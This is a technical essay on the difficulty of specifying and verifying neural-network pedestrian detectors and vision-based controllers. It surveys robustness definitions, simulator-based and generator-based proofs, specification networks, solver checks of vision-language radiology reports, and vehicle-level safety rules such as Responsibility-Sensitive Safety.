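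A detector that always answers "no pedestrian" satisfies the formula, just as it satisfies the rules about shifts and snow. If a detector misses a child beside a parked car, a verifier may be able to prove that it will still miss the child under any small change to the image. The definition in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows this because it only requires the network to keep whatever answer it gives at x₀.

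Researchers can avoid this by requiring f(x) = y₀, where y₀ is a label that a person gave the photograph. A network that misclassifies x₀ then fails the requirement. But the concept enters the specification only through y₀, so "pedestrian" in effect means "within ε of a photograph that somebody labelled as a pedestrian". If the label is wrong, so is the requirement. As an example of imperfect data, Geng and colleagues show a test digit labelled 7 that the network treats as a 1.

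### When a small change alters the right answer

Local robustness also assumes that every image in the neighbourhood has the same correct answer as the image at its centre. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They looked for what they call invariance-based adversarial examples, which are images altered within the permitted limit so that people see something else but the network gives the same answer. In the usual adversarial example, the alteration is so slight that people see no difference, but the network changes its answer.

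The main target was an MNIST network. For 87% of the test images, it provably gives the correct digit as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). This generous limit allows a black background pixel to brighten to 0.4 and a white stroke to fade to 0.6, so a person with an image editor can draw a new stroke two-thirds as bright as the faded old ones.

One of the researchers altered 50 test images in this way by hand. The team altered another 100 using a program they wrote, which looks for the closest image of a different digit after small rotations and shifts. Forty people then labelled the altered images, mixed with ordinary ones.

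| Images, altered by up to 0.4 per pixel | At least 70% of people agreed on a new digit | Network agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The network behaved as the proof guarantees, giving the original label to 96% of the images that the program altered. The proof is valid, but the property is wrong, because it requires the network to call an image a 3 even after the image has become a 5.

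Training for robustness made this worse. An ordinary network agreed with people on 51% of the program's images in which people saw a new digit. Five networks designed to resist small changes agreed on between 8% and 27%. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks with increasing limits, and even limits below 0.1 did some harm. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem without removing it. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that training a network on both kinds of example at once can make it fairly robust to both. People had to label images for that training, because the earlier algorithm did not reliably determine which digit an altered image showed.

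A limit of 0.4 is extreme, and handwritten digits are unusually easy to redraw, but even the much smaller limits used for colour photographs can be too large. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their best CIFAR-10 classifier with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and showed people the images that fooled it. From this small study they estimate that roughly a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels, so people would score about 90% on them. People barely notice most changes of 8 steps, but attacks are designed to find the changes with the most effect. The competition benchmarks use the same limit for some of their CIFAR-10 networks, so a proof for every test image might be neither possible nor desirable.

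The same conflict can arise on a dark road. Suppose a pedestrian in black clothes has a brightness of 14 and the road behind has a brightness of 8. Painting over the pedestrian to match the road changes no pixel by more than 6, so with ε = 8 the picture of the pedestrian and the picture of the empty road are in each other's neighbourhoods. If both pictures are in the test set with correct labels, no detector can meet the robustness requirement for both, because it would have to report a pedestrian on the empty road and ignore the pedestrian in the other picture.

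An engineer can choose a smaller ε for dark scenes. For any image x₀, ε has to be smaller than the distance to the nearest image with a different correct answer. Finding that distance exactly requires knowing the correct answers for all nearby images, which the specification was supposed to supply.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect measure of distance between images is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, which they call aligned, every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a distance, anyone could store one photograph with a pedestrian and one without, and correctly label every new image by checking which of the two is closer. The result does not rule out an imperfect distance that works for small neighbourhoods, but no distance can determine what counts as a pedestrian unless that knowledge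 is already built into it.

### Which images are realistic?

Ideally, the property would cover every image that a car's camera might record, a set researchers call the data manifold. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that specifications should be limited to this set, since there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on inputs the network will never meet. But in most cases nobody has a precise definition of the set, so researchers usually substitute the union of small neighbourhoods around the training images. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) explains that it would ideally verify all "reasonable" inputs, but uses neighbourhoods of test images because the set of reasonable inputs is hard to define.

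The neighbourhood of images that stands in for a definition of "pedestrian" is too small to include an image of the same street a second later. It also includes too many unrealistic images, since most contain noise patterns that no camera would produce, so a detector may fail verification because of an image that could occur only if somebody tampered with the data.

Several researchers have tried to give the region a better shape. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (November 2026) extends randomised smoothing, a method that adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common answer. Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise in every direction and gives a guarantee for a ball around the image. The new method adds more noise in the directions in which nearby real images vary most, so the ball becomes an ellipsoid that extends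 far in those directions and only a little in others. In X-rays, for instance, moving in one of those directions might make a lesion slightly larger or smaller. The shape depends on the sample, so the ellipsoid includes little of any variation that is rare among the neighbouring images.

For models that relate pictures to text, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (June 2026) uses a text prompt to describe a change to the picture, and computes how far the change can go before the model's answer may be different. When the prompt "round" is applied to a picture of a samosa, the answer eventually switches to gyoza. Other tests vary colour, style, texture and background. These changes are closer than noise to what happens on a road, but according to the paper there is no standard measure of whether the computed change matches the word, so the researchers had to judge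 this partly by eye.

Geng and colleagues replace distance with the network's own internal state. For each digit, they record which neurons are on and which are off for nearly all training images of that digit. The precondition is that an image produces this pattern. A verifier can handle it easily because fixing neurons as on or off leaves fewer cases to check. In one setting, the pattern for the digit 1 fitted 959 of 1,135 test images of a 1 and no image of another digit, whereas the distance-based precondition covered no test images.

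However, the pattern describes what the network classifies as a 1, and the network may misclassify some images. In a looser setting, the pattern for 0 fitted 967 of the 980 zeros but also 20 images of other digits. If a verifier proved that the network classifies every image with that pattern as a 0, it would also prove that the network misclassifies those 20.

Even an exact description of the data manifold would leave open the main question of which images show pedestrians. It would separate images that a camera can record from those it can't, and a camera can record both pedestrians and empty streets.

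### Global robustness

Another way to cover more than a few photographs is to drop the photograph from the formula. A classifier is globally robust if

for all x and x′: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then f(x) = f(x′)

Girard-Satabin and colleagues give this definition and call it intractable to verify. It is also too strict for a detector that may receive any array of pixels, for the same reason as the rule about one-pixel shifts. With ε = 8, any image can be turned into any other in at most 32 permitted steps, so the detector would have to give every image the same answer.

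Researchers therefore relax the requirement. Confidence-based robustness, which Cordeiro and colleagues list among the hyper-properties, allows the answer to change where the network is unsure. The path from a pedestrian to an empty street then has to pass through some uncertain images. Another version limits how much the network's numerical score may change:

for all x and x′ in a given box of inputs: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, then |s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ δ

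Here s is one of the network's outputs. If s is 0 for one image and 1 for another at most 32 steps away, then δ must be at least 1/32.

A proof of this property has to consider pairs of inputs. Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and succeeded only with small networks. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also bounds the difference between each neuron in one copy and the same neuron in the other. This difference is often easier to bound than the neurons' values. If a neuron's weighted sums in the two copies differ by at most 0.1, its ReLU outputs also differ by at most 0.1, and if both sums are negative, the outputs are equal. When the bounds are too loose, the tool splits the problem according to whether the difference is positive or negative. It solved more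 of the 817 problems tested, which included ACAS Xu and German traffic signs, than methods that split single neurons, but it is still incomplete.

This kind of guarantee is useful for a controller, because the braking force should not jump when the measured distance to the car in front changes by a few centimetres. For a pedestrian detector, it ensures only that the score changes gradually, but in the dark road example above, the right answer changes between two almost identical images.

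### Is local robustness worth proving?

Researchers who prove robustness argue that a correct detector must have it, but they do not claim that it defines correct behaviour. If a photograph clearly shows a pedestrian and nobody can see a small change made to it, a detector that changes its answer is wrong about one of the two images. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even the most accurate networks fail in this way, and that a car may overlook a pedestrian as a result. They add that a network can't learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns images outside the data set. Someone has to state it separately. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) proposes an alternative to local neighbourhoods but still calls them a fair and effective testbed for robustness.

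The argument is sound as long as ε is small enough that the right answer stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. If ε is larger, a correct detector does not have the property, and training for it does harm. No single value of ε suits all images. Katz and colleagues found that a network's tolerance for change also varies from point to point. At one of the ACAS Xu inputs they tested, the advisory could change within a distance of 0.05, and at another it was provably constant up to 0.1. They concluded that engineers will have to set acceptable limits for each point individually.

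A failed proof can be more informative than a successful one. A counterexample is a specific image, and anyone can look at it and decide whether it still shows a pedestrian. If it does, the detector has a real fault, and finding it required only one labelled photograph, not a definition of "pedestrian". A successful proof rules out such faults only in images close to that photograph.

Seshia and colleagues consider robustness insufficient by itself, partly because some misclassifications matter more than others. If a small change to the input makes the detector call a pedestrian a cyclist, the car should still brake, but it may not if the change removes the pedestrian from the list of detected objects. Both errors violate the standard robustness formula, so to distinguish them an engineer has to write a postcondition that permits the confusion with a cyclist and forbids the omission.

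## Simulators and second networks as stand-ins for a definition

The robustness properties that verifiers prove contain no definition of "pedestrian", so some researchers have tried to use another program as the definition. A driving simulator draws a pedestrian whenever its settings include one, and a second neural network can classify images by whether they show a pedestrian. With either program in the specification, an engineer can write P and Q without a formula over pixels. The proof then depends on how well that program defines "pedestrian".

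### From "all images" to "all scene settings"

Girard-Satabin and colleagues based their framework, CAMUS, on simulators because car makers already use them to train and test detectors. A simulator starts from a list of settings s, such as the shape of the road, the weather, and the number and positions of pedestrians. Its rendering program g turns the settings into an image g(s), and the detector f processes that image. The detection requirement then becomes

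for every s in S: Φ(s, f(g(s)))

where S is the set of permitted settings and Φ is a relation between the settings and the detector's output. For example, Φ could require that for every pedestrian in s, the detector lists someone within half a metre of that position. An engineer can write this down because the positions are numbers in s. Nobody has to describe what a pedestrian looks like, since a pedestrian is whatever g draws when s contains one.

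In the strictest version, the detector has to recover every setting, so f(g(s)) = s. A more practical version allows an error of up to ε:

for every s in S: ‖s − f(g(s))‖ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the distance between two lists of settings. The engineer can also leave out settings that don't matter for driving, such as decoration. Once a verifier has proved the detector correct in this sense, car makers could use it in countries with different traffic rules and would need a new proof only for the software that decides how to drive.

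Hidden pedestrians still cause trouble, because a scene with a child crouching behind a parked van can produce the same image as the scene without the child. The detector gives one answer for that image, and the answer can be within ε of both scenes' lists of settings only if the lists are within 2ε of each other. Girard-Satabin and colleagues write that the relaxed requirement doesn't need every image to come from a single list of settings, but this is true only if all the lists that produce the same image are that close together. Unlike a photograph, a simulator can record which object supplied each pixel, so the engineer can avoid the problem by limiting the requirement to pedestrians with, say, at least 200 visible pixels.

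The published test of CAMUS used a short Python script instead of a driving simulator. The script places white pixels, which represent obstacles, in a black image. The network should output "change direction" if the lower half of the image contains an obstacle, and "no change" otherwise. The researchers trained networks for three image sizes and used four SMT solvers to try to prove, with a limit of one hour, that the networks never miss an obstacle in the lower half.

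| Image size | Images in the simulated data | Images used for training and testing | Time for Z3 | Time for CVC4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 512 | 512 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s |
| 5 × 5 | 2,672 | 1,000 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s |
| 7 × 7 | 19,650 | 1,000 | 434 s | no answer |

The other two solvers, Yices and Colibri, settled none of the three cases.

A computer could test 19,650 images in a moment, but the proof covers many more. The researchers gave the solver, Z3, only one rule about the simulator, that each pixel is 0 or 1, which allows 2⁴⁹ images of 7 × 7 pixels. Testing all of them at a billion per second would take more than six days, while Z3 took about seven minutes to complete the proof.

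The experiment doesn't test the most interesting part of CAMUS, though, because the solver never had to reason about a rendering program. An obstacle here is a white pixel, which Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge is already a formal definition, and they left rendering programs to later work. They give results only for missed obstacles, so a network that always answered "change direction" would pass that test. The project's web page, LRI's *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists the same three image sizes and describes larger ones as in progress.

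A realistic simulator may have thousands or millions of settings, and a verifier would need bounds on everything its renderer can draw. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) makes a start on this for scenes made of Gaussian splats, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer fits to photographs. The method bounds every pixel over a continuous range of camera positions, for example while the camera moves 10 centimetres past a toy bulldozer. When the blobs' order in depth is uncertain, it has to allow for several orders at once, which can make the bounds very loose. The blobs are also unlabelled, so somebody would still have to mark the ones that belong to a person.

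### Generators that draw the camera's view

Other researchers replace the renderer with a neural network that has learned to draw similar images, because existing verifiers can handle networks. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, applied this idea to a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway, using a camera on the wing. (The first author is Sydney Katz; Guy Katz led the work on Reluplex.) To say which images the controller should handle, they would have had to define all pixel arrays that look like a runway. They instead trained a generator that draws a runway from four numbers:

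- the aircraft's distance from the centre line, p, from −11 to 11 metres;
- its heading error, θ, from −30 to 30 degrees;
- two latent variables, which have no set meaning and account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible.

The generator was trained against a second network, which was itself trained to distinguish the generator's images from the training examples. The researchers then trained a smaller ReLU network, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate the generator, so that a verifier could handle it. They also shrank the images. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), a later work on the same problem, reports that the originals were colour images of 200 × 360 pixels and that the controller received grey ones of 8 × 16, a reduction from 216,000 numbers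 to 128.

The generator's output is the controller's input, so the two together form one network with only four inputs. The controller estimates p and θ from the image, and the aircraft steers at an angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ, using those estimates. The proof then went as follows:

1. The researchers divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
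2. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all positions, headings and latent values.
3. The equations of motion gave every cell that the aircraft might reach next.
4. A cell counted as possibly unsafe if it was off the runway or might lead to a possibly unsafe cell.

The aircraft provably stays on the runway from all the other cells, which include every position on the runway as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the cells that remained in doubt, the aircraft was near an edge and pointing outwards. The researchers also proved that an aircraft that starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds and stays there.

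These results hold only for images the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz, Corso and colleagues computed the distance from each of the 10,000 training images to its nearest match among the generator's images. This exposed a flaw in an alternative generator, which could draw the runway only between the dashes of the centre line. But the training images came from a flight simulator and showed a single 200-metre stretch of runway, so the distances don't capture how simulated images differ from those of a real camera. The researchers also had to narrow the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because values near the edge often produced faulty images. This removed 36% of latent pairs from the proof but did little harm by their distance measure.

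Latent variables also make proofs harder. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which values correspond to real conditions, and the verifier has to allow for a wide range that includes images no camera would record. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the latent variables, so that each state produces exactly one image. It also trained the generator to make the controller respond as it would to the real image, since errors in the background matter little if the controller ignores them. On a simulated braking car and three standard control problems, the bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with an older type of generator. However, because each state has only one image, the proof doesn't cover variation in light or weather.

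*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but ties them to physical quantities such as lighting, so that a range of latent values means a range of conditions. Its generator reproduces unseen images more accurately than older ones with up to 130 times as many parameters. On an emergency braking problem with grey images and an older generator, an earlier verifier could neither prove safety nor find a failure for 38% of the starting states. The paper's improved verifier did one or the other for every state. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it did so for over 80% of the states with the new generator.

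This is progress on the second obstacle, the proof itself. It also changes the specification, because if the state includes the distance to a pedestrian, the requirement is about distances and speeds, as it was for the software that avoids pedestrians already on the detector's list. But the proof covers only the pedestrian images that the generator produces, and the generator learned to produce them from examples.

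### Networks as definitions

Xie and colleagues borrow their definition from a network that recognises things. Let f be the network that controls the car and h a second network trained to detect stop signs. The requirement is

for every image x: if h(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "brake"

They call h a specification network. Both networks receive the same image, so an engineer can combine them in one formula and give it to an existing solver, with few changes to the solver.

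They tried this on 2,200 tasks, half with MNIST digits and half with ten classes of German traffic signs. The networks were tiny. For the first property in the table below, the traffic-sign networks had 36 hidden neurons and their specification networks had 15. To keep the proofs manageable, they shrank the traffic signs to 16 × 16 pixels and some of the digits to 14 × 14.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
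|---|---|---|
| If h assigns the image to a class, so does f | counterexamples, and one task unfinished | proved for all networks |
| If the image resembles the training data, f is confident of its answer | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| The outputs of f and h never differ by more than ε | counterexamples | counterexamples |

So every digit task that finished ended with a counterexample. Xie and colleagues note that they had not trained the networks to satisfy these properties.

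The 50 tasks that ended in a proof are harder to interpret. Xie and colleagues believe these proofs succeeded because the traffic sign images have low resolution. Some specification networks may also have seldom or never recognised their sign, since the property is trivially true if h never assigns an image to the class. The property has no precondition, so f has to agree with h even on noise. Two separately trained networks are unlikely to do that, and none of the digit networks did. Without accuracy figures for each specification network, the proofs are weak evidence of how well f recognises traffic signs.

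In the second property, h has a different job, which is to exclude unrealistic images. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. An autoencoder usually does this well for images like its training data and badly for others. If r(x) is the reconstruction, the property has the form

for every image x: if the distance between r(x) and x is at most ε, then P(x, f(x))

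where P is the original requirement. When the researchers left the autoencoder out, the solver's counterexamples were often random noise, and none looked like a digit. With it, the examples they show do look like digits, which makes them much more useful for finding faults.

The filter can also exclude images that matter. An autoencoder that has seen few wheelchair users may reconstruct images of them badly, and the proof would then leave those images out as unrealistic. A smaller ε makes this more likely, and a larger one lets in more noise. Xie and colleagues also describe the property they tested as requiring a correct answer with high confidence, but the formula requires only the confidence, so a network that is confidently wrong would satisfy it.

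*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) applied a learned definition to a much larger network, which Audi had developed as a backup system. The network reads a camera image and outputs the next point for the car to drive to. The goal was to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering far to the left". People labelled images by whether the road bends to the right, and a small classifier learned to predict these labels from the values of neurons near the end of the network. The verifier then had to examine only the last few layers, searching for neuron values that would make the classifier output "bends right" and the network steer far left.

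Allowing every possible neuron value would have produced unrealistic counterexamples. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's smallest and largest values on the training images, and in some cases also the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. The proof covers only values within these limits, so the car needs a monitor that warns when a value falls outside them.

The researchers proved the statement about steering far left, but could not prove that the network never outputs a straight course when the road bends right. For some other concepts, such as vehicles in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had discarded that information before the last layers because it wasn't needed for steering.

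The proof assumes that the classifier is right about every possible image. If it isn't, Cheng and colleagues weaken the guarantee to a probability of 1 − γ, where γ is the probability that an image has the property and the classifier misses it. This guarantee can look stronger than it is. If 5% of images show a pedestrian and the classifier misses one in ten of those, γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, yet the proof doesn't cover 10% of the images with pedestrians.

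### When both networks are wrong

A proof with a specification network h shows that two learned programs agree in a certain way. They can agree in that way even if neither recognises a person in a wheelchair. The engineer could verify h against a third network, but would then need a reason to trust that one. The chain has to end with a network that people trust because it did well in tests.

The agreement still has some value. Suppose a verifier proves that f brakes whenever h detects a pedestrian. Then f can fail to brake for a pedestrian only if h misses that pedestrian, so f misses no more pedestrians than h does. If tests show that h misses one in 10,000, then f misses at most one in 10,000. However, the developers could have run f on the same test images and measured its errors directly. The proof is therefore worth the effort mainly if h has gone through much more testing than anyone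 could repeat for f, for instance because f changes with every software update.

Xie and colleagues recommend training h on different data from f, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. This helps find faults in f. If f and h each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, h detects a pedestrian that f misses in about 0.99% of cases. The property is then false, and the verifier can find one of these cases. A proof succeeds only if no such cases exist, so after a successful proof, h also misses every pedestrian that f misses, even if the two networks were trained separately.

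Separately trained networks may also be less independent than they seem. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mention that adversarial examples can transfer between networks and even between datasets, so an image that fools one network may fool another trained on different data. Datasets also tend to have the same gaps, such as the shortage of wheelchair users and children in public driving data.

The other reply is that regulators, or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could issue reference networks. This is the more promising of the two, because many organisations could test one network far more thoroughly than a single car maker could. They could publish its known errors and correct them for everybody. But an error that nobody found would affect every manufacturer. Manufacturers would also have to copy the reference network's false alarms, such as those for mannequins.

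The size of the reference network is another difficulty. A reference network deserves trust if it is better than the detectors it judges, and better networks are usually larger. The verifier has to analyze it together with f, even though the car doesn't have to run it. The networks in Xie and colleagues' proofs had 51 hidden neurons in total.

The method of Cheng and colleagues is more exposed to shared errors than a separate specification network, because their classifier takes its input from the neurons of the network it is meant to check. If the early layers of Audi's network don't register a bend, neither the steering output nor the classifier can respond to it. The proof will then leave out the images on which the network is most likely to steer wrongly.

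### The gap between rendered and real images

Simulators avoid one of these problems because their labels are right by construction. If s contains a pedestrian, the simulator has a record of where the pedestrian is. Engineers can also read the list of settings and notice that it has no wheelchairs, whereas they can't find that omission by reading the weights of a specification network.

A proof about simulated images carries over to the road only with two further premises: S contains a setting for every scene the car will meet, and the detector responds to a real photograph as it would to the rendered one. The first premise fails if, say, the simulator has no people carrying umbrellas. The second may fail because the detector has learned to recognise a peculiarity of the rendering, such as unusually sharp outlines. Girard-Satabin and colleagues likewise ask that simulated images be realistic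 and cover sufficiently varied situations. Neither premise has a proof, and a proof would require a mathematical description of the images that real cameras record, which the simulator was supposed to replace.

Developers can reduce the gap by verifying one detector against several simulators. Girard-Satabin and colleagues show how to do this by comparing only the settings that matter, such as the pedestrians' positions. A detector that relies on a peculiarity of one renderer would probably fail with another. Developers can also measure how often the detector is wrong on real photographs and include those error rates in a proof about the whole car.

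Even with the gap, a simulator can cover combinations that nobody thought to test. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a fatal accident in which a car's camera failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky, a combination a human tester would hardly have thought of. If a simulator has separate settings for truck colour and sky brightness, a proof for every s covers white trucks against bright skies.

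Failures found in simulation are also easier to trust than proofs. Engineers can recreate a failure on a test track and see whether the real car makes the same mistake, but they can't recreate every scene a proof covers. Akinwande and colleagues cite evidence that failures found with learned image generators carry over to real systems. They also say that a guarantee holds for the real system only to the extent that the camera model is accurate.

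### Vision-language models as a source of predicates

A specification network usually recognises one concept, and somebody has to train it. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text, can describe thousands of things without special training. It could supply the predicates of a logical formula, such as "there is a person on the crossing", for a solver to reason about. But these models are far too large for current verifiers, so the solver has to work with the model's text output.

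*Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) did this for chest X-rays. A radiology report has a findings section, which lists what is visible, and an impression, which gives the diagnoses. A model may report a blunted costophrenic angle (the corner between the ribs and the diaphragm) but omit the diagnosis it implies, fluid around the lung. It may also give a diagnosis that none of its findings support.

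The check starts with a language model that converts the findings into a list of yes-or-no values, counting anything the report doesn't mention as absent. A set of logical rules then links findings to diagnoses. Another language model drafted these rules from clinical guidelines, and clinicians corrected them. Finally, the SMT solver Z3 searches for a case where the findings and rules are true but the diagnosis is false. If there is none, the diagnosis follows from the findings and rules.

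The researchers tested seven models on five collections of X-rays. On average, between 95.6% and 99.4% of a model's diagnoses followed from its own findings. The model with the highest figure, Qwen3-VL-8B, included only 87% of the diagnoses its findings implied, so its high figure reflects caution more than accuracy.

Singh and colleagues also used the solver to filter out unsupported diagnoses, and compared the results with the labels in two of the collections. Precision (the share of stated diagnoses that are right) rose for every model, but recall (the share of actual conditions that the model names) fell. For MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, precision rose by 17.8 percentage points and recall fell by 3.3 on one collection, while on the other precision rose by only 0.2 points and recall fell by 6.0. Singh and colleagues regard the lower recall as a small loss in exchange for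 fewer false alarms. That seems doubtful for the second collection, where the filter removed a noticeable number of correct diagnoses for almost no gain in precision.

The solver proves only the step from reported findings to diagnosis. If the model overlooks the blunted angle and reports nothing unusual, a diagnosis of no disease is consistent with the findings, so the report passes. Singh and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes accurate perception and a faithful translation into logic. They checked 100 translations by hand and found no errors, and they rely on the radiologist to check the findings against the image.

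A car has no radiologist to check what a vision-language model reports. If the model wrote "adult on the crossing, 12 metres ahead", a solver could prove that the car has to brake, but as with any other detector, the proof would not cover an adult whom the model failed to mention. The check also applies to one report at a time, whereas a proof with a specification network covers all images in advance. The vision-language model adds a much larger vocabulary, so engineers can write rules about strollers, crutches and road works without training a network for each. They still have to test whether the model uses those words correctly for a given image.

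## Specifying the vehicle instead of the detector

Simulators and second networks supply a definition of "pedestrian" that somebody then has to trust. Another approach is to do without a definition. The goal is for the car to keep its distance from people, and an engineer can specify that with positions and speeds, without describing what a person looks like to a camera.

Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could specify a module that recognises humans, and wrote that "when the problem is too hard, perhaps we should change the problem". They suggested specifying the "end-to-end" behaviour of the whole car, or at least of a part that engineers can specify precisely. Their example is that a moving car keeps a minimum distance from every object. They point out that this property doesn't mention any learned component. For testing the recognition module, they would accept a "likely specification",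 which a program infers from the module's behaviour.

Engineers call a requirement on the whole machine in its surroundings a system-level property. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) tested one in a driving simulator. A simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a disabled car while keeping a minimum distance from the cones. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car began to change lanes when the estimate fell below 15 metres. The researchers' software searched for a crash by slightly varying the scene, including the positions of the objects and the colour of the disabled car. The network missed the cones when the car behind them was orange, so the simulated car changed lanes too late and hit the disabled car.

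Here too, the simulator's record of positions took the place of a definition. But the software searches for failures only by running simulations, so it can't prove that there are none.

### What to require, assume and specify

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), separated three kinds of statement that engineers easily confuse. For the car, they might read:

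- The requirement R describes how the world should be: the moving car never hits a person.
- The assumptions W describe how the world is, whatever the software does: the brakes slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second, and everyone in the car's path is on the detector's list at the right distance.
- The specification S describes what the machine must do, using only what it can sense or control at its boundary: if anyone on the list is closer than the stopping distance, the machine applies the brakes.

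The engineer then has to prove that S and W together imply R.

R can contain the word "person" because no computer has to evaluate R. Zave and Jackson ask only for an informal explanation of each basic term, clear enough for people to recognise what it refers to. S doesn't need a definition of "person" either, because "anyone on the list" means an entry in the computer's memory. But the second assumption in W is the detection requirement. The proof about the car depends on it, even though the engineer no longer has to prove it.

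Whether S is easy to write depends on where the engineer draws the machine's boundary. If the machine is only the software that runs after the detector, its input is a list of positions and S is a formula about distances. If it includes the detector, its input is an array of pixels and S has to be about pixels. Leaving the detector out makes a proof possible, but it doesn't make W true. The airbag that opened at a pothole met its specification S, and the mistake was in W.

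### Why "never hit" cannot be absolute

No car can satisfy R at normal speeds, even with perfect perception. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) needs 10 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second. If someone steps out from behind a van 5 metres ahead, the car hits them at about 7 metres per second even if it brakes immediately.

This is also a problem for verifiers, which usually let everything outside the machine behave in any way the assumptions don't exclude. Seshia and colleagues say that in city traffic this would produce so many false failures that the results would be useless. W therefore has to limit what other people are assumed to do.

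Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of such limits in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car may be involved in a collision but must never cause one, and formulas determine who caused it. One formula gives the minimum distance to whatever is ahead. For a stationary person, it is:

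d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed and ρ is its response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the car accelerates at rate a throughout the response time and then brakes at rate b. The first two terms are the distance covered before braking starts, and the third is the braking distance from the speed reached by then.

If v = 10 metres per second, ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 metres per second² and b = 5 metres per second², the three terms are 5, 0.25 and 12.1 metres, so the car has to stay at least 17.35 metres away. If the object ahead is a moving vehicle, the full formula subtracts the distance that vehicle would cover while braking as hard as it can.

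The calculated distance is accurate only if the input values are. On a wet road, b might be 3 instead of 5, which would make the distance 25.4 metres. People hidden from view are a harder problem. If a person might appear 2 metres ahead at any moment and stop there, the original values allow a speed of only 1.9 metres per second, or about 7 km/h. Cars would have to pass every parked van at little more than walking pace. The model avoids this by assuming reasonable behaviour, such as a limit on how fast a hidden person will emerge. If a child runs out faster than that, the car can hit and injure the child without being to blame under the model.

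In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The law on careless driving already holds people to almost the same standard. This standard is not a formal specification, and courts apply it case by case. A careful driver who sees a ball roll across the road slows down in case a child follows. The distance formula would not require a car to slow down, because the ball has left its path and the child is not in view. An engineer could add a rule about balls, but would then need another for ice-cream vans. But the engineer can't work out from the legal phrase whether 17 metres is far enough.

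UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane, is closer to a formula. It requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. It gives a number for the pedestrian's speed but no formula for what counts as a pedestrian. On test tracks, engineers use dummies in place of people, so a car must brake for a dummy to pass the test.

### Braking for any object

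The minimum-distance rule that Seshia and colleagues proposed applies to every object, so it doesn't require deciding which ones are people. Salay and Czarnecki examine this idea by comparing two requirements, "detect all pedestrians within 10 meters" and "detect obstacles within 10 meters". They think engineers could specify the second precisely and program it with lidar, radar and ordinary signal processing. It is also the stronger requirement, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. With the values used above, 10 metres is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle at speeds up to 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h).

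They suggest giving this requirement to a separate, programmed component, which alone would be responsible for safety. The learned pedestrian detector would improve the driving within the limits set by that component. They call this arrangement a safety envelope.

"Obstacle" is easier to define than "pedestrian", but the definition still needs a threshold. Suppose the software treats anything that reflects laser pulses from more than 30 centimetres above the road as an obstacle. It may then miss a person lying in the road and include a drifting plastic bag or steam from a manhole.

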